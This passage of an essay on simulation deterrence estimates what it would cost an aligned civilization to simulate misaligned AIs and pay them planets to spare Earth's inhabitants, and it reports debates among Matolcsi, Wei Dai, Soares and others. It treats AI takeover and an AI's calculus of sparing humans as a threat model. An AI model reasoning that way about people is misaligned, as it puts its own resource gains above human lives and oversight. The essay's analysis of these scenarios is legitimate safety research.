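Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a civilization that waits for the universe to cool might do far more computing with the same energy. The radiation left over from the big bang sets the lowest temperature a computer can reach without spending energy on cooling. That temperature is now 2.7 kelvin and drops as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, set by faint radiation from the accelerating expansion.

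Sandberg and colleagues argued that a joule saved until then would erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today. They called the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggested it as a reason astronomers see no aliens.

Computing at such temperatures would be extremely slow. Even a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues thought a more realistic machine would run at about 10^−8 kelvin, because below that quantum effects limit its reliability more than heat does. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the gain over computing at today's background temperature would be around 270 million-fold.

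Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilization now gains nothing by waiting. Erasing a bit pushes disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory, and Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that this entropy must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things at different temperatures. An engine that runs on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can clear the memory and push the entropy into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far out of balance the bodies were at the start, not on when it erases them.

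Bennett and colleagues agreed that a civilization would benefit from waiting once it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such imbalance. They saw no reason for it to wait before then.

Simulation deterrence doesn't depend much on who is right about whether waiting for a colder universe allows more computing. The simulators can wait, since nobody inside a simulation can tell the date outside it. If waiting works, the computing takes an even smaller share of their resources, and if it doesn't, they still have about 10^80 operations. Waiting wouldn't increase the number of planets they can give away, though.

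### The price of a simulation

The table compares four kinds of simulation:

- The cheapest is a young AI that runs for ten years on all the AI chips sold through 2025, with ten billion sensors to feed and simple programs in place of people.
- The next runs eight billion human minds for thirty years, at 10^16 operations per second each.
- The third is a mature AI that uses the Sun's whole output for ten years.
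- The last is a real planet that keeps a star like the Sun occupied for 4.5 billion years while life evolves and builds an AI.

Planets and operations can be added together by measuring each as a share of the total available in the reachable universe, which is the simplest common measure. One planet is 10^−21 of the planets and one operation is 10^−80 of the operations, so a planet is worth about 10^59 operations. This exchange rate is reasonable, since a planetary computer would take about three billion years to perform that many.

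Giving an AI a 99% chance of being in a simulation takes roughly 10^4 runs if one civilization in a hundred succeeds at alignment, or roughly 10^12 runs if one in ten billion does. Each AI receives ten planets.

| Simulation | One run uses | Share for 10^4 runs | With payments | Share for 10^12 runs | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young AI with thin surroundings | 3 × 10^32 operations | 3 × 10^−44 | 10^−16 | 3 × 10^−36 | 10^−8 |
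| Thirty years with eight billion minds | 10^35 operations | 10^−41 | 10^−16 | 10^−33 | 10^−8 |
| Mature AI for ten years | 4 × 10^52 operations | 4 × 10^−24 | 10^−16 | 4 × 10^−16 | 10^−8 |
| Replica planet with its own star | 4.5 billion years of the star's light | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−7 |

The totals in the first three rows are the same because the payments are so much larger than the computing. A trillion simulations with full payments take a hundred-millionth of the budget. Nelson's ceiling of a hundred-thousandth of the budget would cover a thousand times as many. Without the payments, it would cover 10^40 runs of the second kind.

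These shares depend on how far the civilization spreads. If its probes traveled at only a tenth of the speed of light, the available resources would shrink by a factor of about 125, and a trillion simulations with payments would take about a millionth of them.

Matolcsi's moral commitments would add little relative to the resources of the reachable universe. Giving all eight billion people in a run an afterlife of a billion years would take about 2.5 × 10^42 operations. That is 25 million times as many as the simulation itself, but this much computation would still be worth far less than one planet. Greenblatt similarly guessed that an AI could scan people's brains and run them later using much less than 10^−25 of the universe.

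Even a modest reward can take more computing than the simulation did. An AI that only wants to survive might accept a server to run on as its reward. A server as powerful as all the AI chips sold through 2025 would perform about 10^39 operations in a billion years, ten thousand times as many as it would take to simulate eight billion human minds for thirty years.

### Where computing exceeds the payment

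Ten planets are worth about 10^60 operations. A thirty-year simulation would have to use more than 10^51 operations per simulated second for its computing to exceed that payment. Simulating a million microscopes in constant use would take about 10^35 operations per simulated second. Even if the simulators underestimated that figure by a factor of 10^16, the computing would not exceed the payment.

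Simulating every atom of the Earth would take about 10^65 operations per second, far above the level at which computing would matter more than payments. One such simulation would use about a millionth of the entire computing budget. The claim that payments matter more than computing therefore depends on the simulators being able to leave out most of the planet's physics, though they wouldn't need to be especially good at it.

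With a mature AI, whether the computing exceeds the payment depends on how large the AI gets and how long the simulators watch. If the AI used one star's output, its computing would exceed the payment after about 250 million years. If it used all the starlight of the Milky Way, which Ord puts at 4 × 10^37 watts, this would take less than a day.

Matolcsi wants people left in peace for a billion years. If the simulators watched an AI with one star for that whole time instead of inspecting its code, the computing would take four times as many resources as the payment.

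By the table's measure, a replica planet's star is equivalent to about 200 planets, which is 20 times what the AI would receive. If life built an AI on only one such planet in a thousand, each takeover would use up the equivalent of 200,000 planets. A trillion takeovers would then use a five-thousandth of the budget, 20 times Nelson's ceiling. Real planets could serve as a fallback for thousands or millions of simulations, but hardly for a trillion.

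### What a year's delay costs the AI

Ten planets may be far too little, because that figure is based on an AI in base reality losing only the Earth by sparing people. The AI could also lose time if it cannot turn the Earth into a probe factory.

Ord calculated that about three galaxies become unreachable every year. That is one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but on the budget above it amounts to 200 billion planets. An AI that valued planets linearly and expected a one-year delay would not be swayed by an offer of ten planets.

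If alien civilizations are expanding towards us, each year of delay also lets them take territory the AI could have had. Matolcsi reasoned that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. He concluded that the AI loses at most a hundred-millionth of its reachable resources for each year of delay. This limit is too low. A sphere with a radius of 100 million light years loses about three parts in a hundred million of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light year, so the loss would be about three times his figure if aliens were that close on every side.

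For an AI that values planets linearly, the total reward must exceed the AI's loss multiplied by the odds against success. The table applies this to a one-year delay, assuming that both sides start with equally large universes. The figures in brackets are the number of people who would have to give up their entire share if the universe's resources were divided equally among everyone now alive.

| Chance of success | Payment if a year costs one part in five billion | Payment if a year costs one part in a hundred million |
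|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10^−10 (2 people) | 10^−8 (80 people) |
| 1 in 100 | 2 × 10^−8 (160 people) | 10^−6 (8,000 people) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10^−7 (1,600 people) | 10^−5 (80,000 people) |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10^−4 (1.6 million people) | 1% (80 million people) |
| 1 in 10 billion | Twice everything | 100 times everything |

Matolcsi thought enough people cared about their families' survival to raise about a ten-millionth of humanity's resources quite easily, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. That amount would compensate an AI for a year's delay if at least one civilization in 500 succeeds at alignment. If aliens were closing in, at least one in 11 would have to succeed.

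Greenblatt reached a figure of similar size another way. He supposed that naturally evolved life, here or elsewhere, ends up controlling 1% of all resources and uses a millionth of that share to save other species from their AIs. This comes to a hundred-millionth of all resources. Soares accepted the 1% for the sake of argument, but doubted that aliens would use a millionth of their resources to rescue strangers when they could help creatures more like themselves.

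The last row of the table changes the estimate of what the civilization has enough resources to do. If only one civilization in ten billion succeeds, each successful one could still run a trillion simulations and give every AI ten planets. But no number of planets it could give would make up for a one-year delay to an AI that wanted as many planets as possible.

How much an AI would lose by sparing people therefore depends largely on whether doing so slows it down. Matolcsi thought a sensible AI would solve its own alignment problem and think through questions about simulations before it launched probes that it might lose control over. If that took a while, it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime and lose little by leaving the Earth alone. Ord argues that for a human civilization, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the speed of the probes, by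 even one part in five billion. By his figures, a wait of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies. An AI with the same priorities would be in no great hurry, and what it gave up by sparing people could shrink towards the resources of a single planet.

Habryka thought the greater problem for the AI would be risk. While people are alive and the AI has not yet spread beyond the Earth, they might build a rival AI, or some other disaster might destroy it. For an AI that wants to maximize the number of planets it controls, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as 5,000 years of delay. Matolcsi's terms reduce this risk because they let the AI stop anyone from building a rival. He also expected the AI to have secured its position before it spared anybody.

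For AIs with limited goals, which have no use for three more galaxies, the delay hardly matters.

Ord's estimate of the yearly loss also assumes that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion, keeps a constant density. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, only neighbouring civilizations would limit how far a civilization could travel, and an AI could start late without losing galaxies to the expansion.

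### What else the resources could do

Any resources the aligned civilization uses on misaligned AIs are unavailable for anything else. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that an advanced civilization could fill the accessible universe with happy people, so each year of delay means a vast number of possible lives are never lived. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, to raise the chance that anyone settles the universe at all.

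By the same reasoning, even ten planets look like a lot to give up. If a mind takes 10^16 operations per second, 10^80 operations would support about 3 × 10^54 hundred-year lives. Ten planets correspond to 3 × 10^34 of those lives. An Earth that a misaligned AI left alone, with eight billion people on it for a billion years, would have about 8 × 10^16 such lives. Someone who simply adds up happy lives would therefore keep the ten planets.

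The civilization must also expect to give away more planets than it saves. If the AI loses a year, the civilization gives up about 200 billion planets for each one it saves, even after allowing for how rarely it will be in a position to hand any over. The trade makes sense only for people who think that saving the Earth's inhabitants matters more than having a slightly larger share of an already enormous universe.

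Matolcsi accepted that the trade was bad for a total utilitarian, but said he wanted it because he did not want his friends and their children to die. He worried that he might stop caring. A million years after surviving the arrival of superintelligence, he might decide that he was a total utilitarian after all and keep the ten planets.

Wei Dai thought that was likely, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow, ignored in adulthood, to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way, which would be one cent for a man worth a million dollars.

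Dai answered that the cent would matter more to people in the far future than it does to us. People now get less from each extra dollar, partly because they spend money on means to other ends and the best opportunities run out. Utilitarians who could turn resources directly into what they valued would find their last planet worth as much as their first. He also doubted that they would feel they owed anything to their former selves.

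Soares guessed that one large universe is worth more than two universes half its size, just as two people have more fun in one room than alone in separate rooms. He thought this would make the trade a mistake even if nothing were lost in making it.

That objection has more force against large trades than against small ones. Suppose the value of a universe grew with the square of its resources. Giving up a ten-millionth of them would then lose two ten-millionths of the value. The rule has a greater effect on what the civilization gets in return. One planet out of 10^21 would be worth only 10^−42 of a full universe, so the rescued Earth would count for practically nothing. Soares's view therefore gives the civilization little reason to want the trade, even though it would lose very little by making it.

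Matolcsi's main reply was that a willing minority could run the simulations with their own shares of the resources, so the utilitarians would not have to contribute. He added that a future in which nobody wanted to do this, or nobody was free to, would not sound very glorious to him.

The number of people needed depends on what the AI would accept and on the odds that a civilization succeeds. If ten planets for each AI are enough, one person could provide the planets for ten thousand simulations with less than a millionth of an equal share of the reachable universe. If the AI must also be compensated for a year's delay and one civilization in a hundred succeeds, 160 people would have to give up their entire shares. If only one in a million succeeds, 1.6 million people would have to do so, or everyone, including those who agree with Soares, would have to contribute 0.02% of their share.
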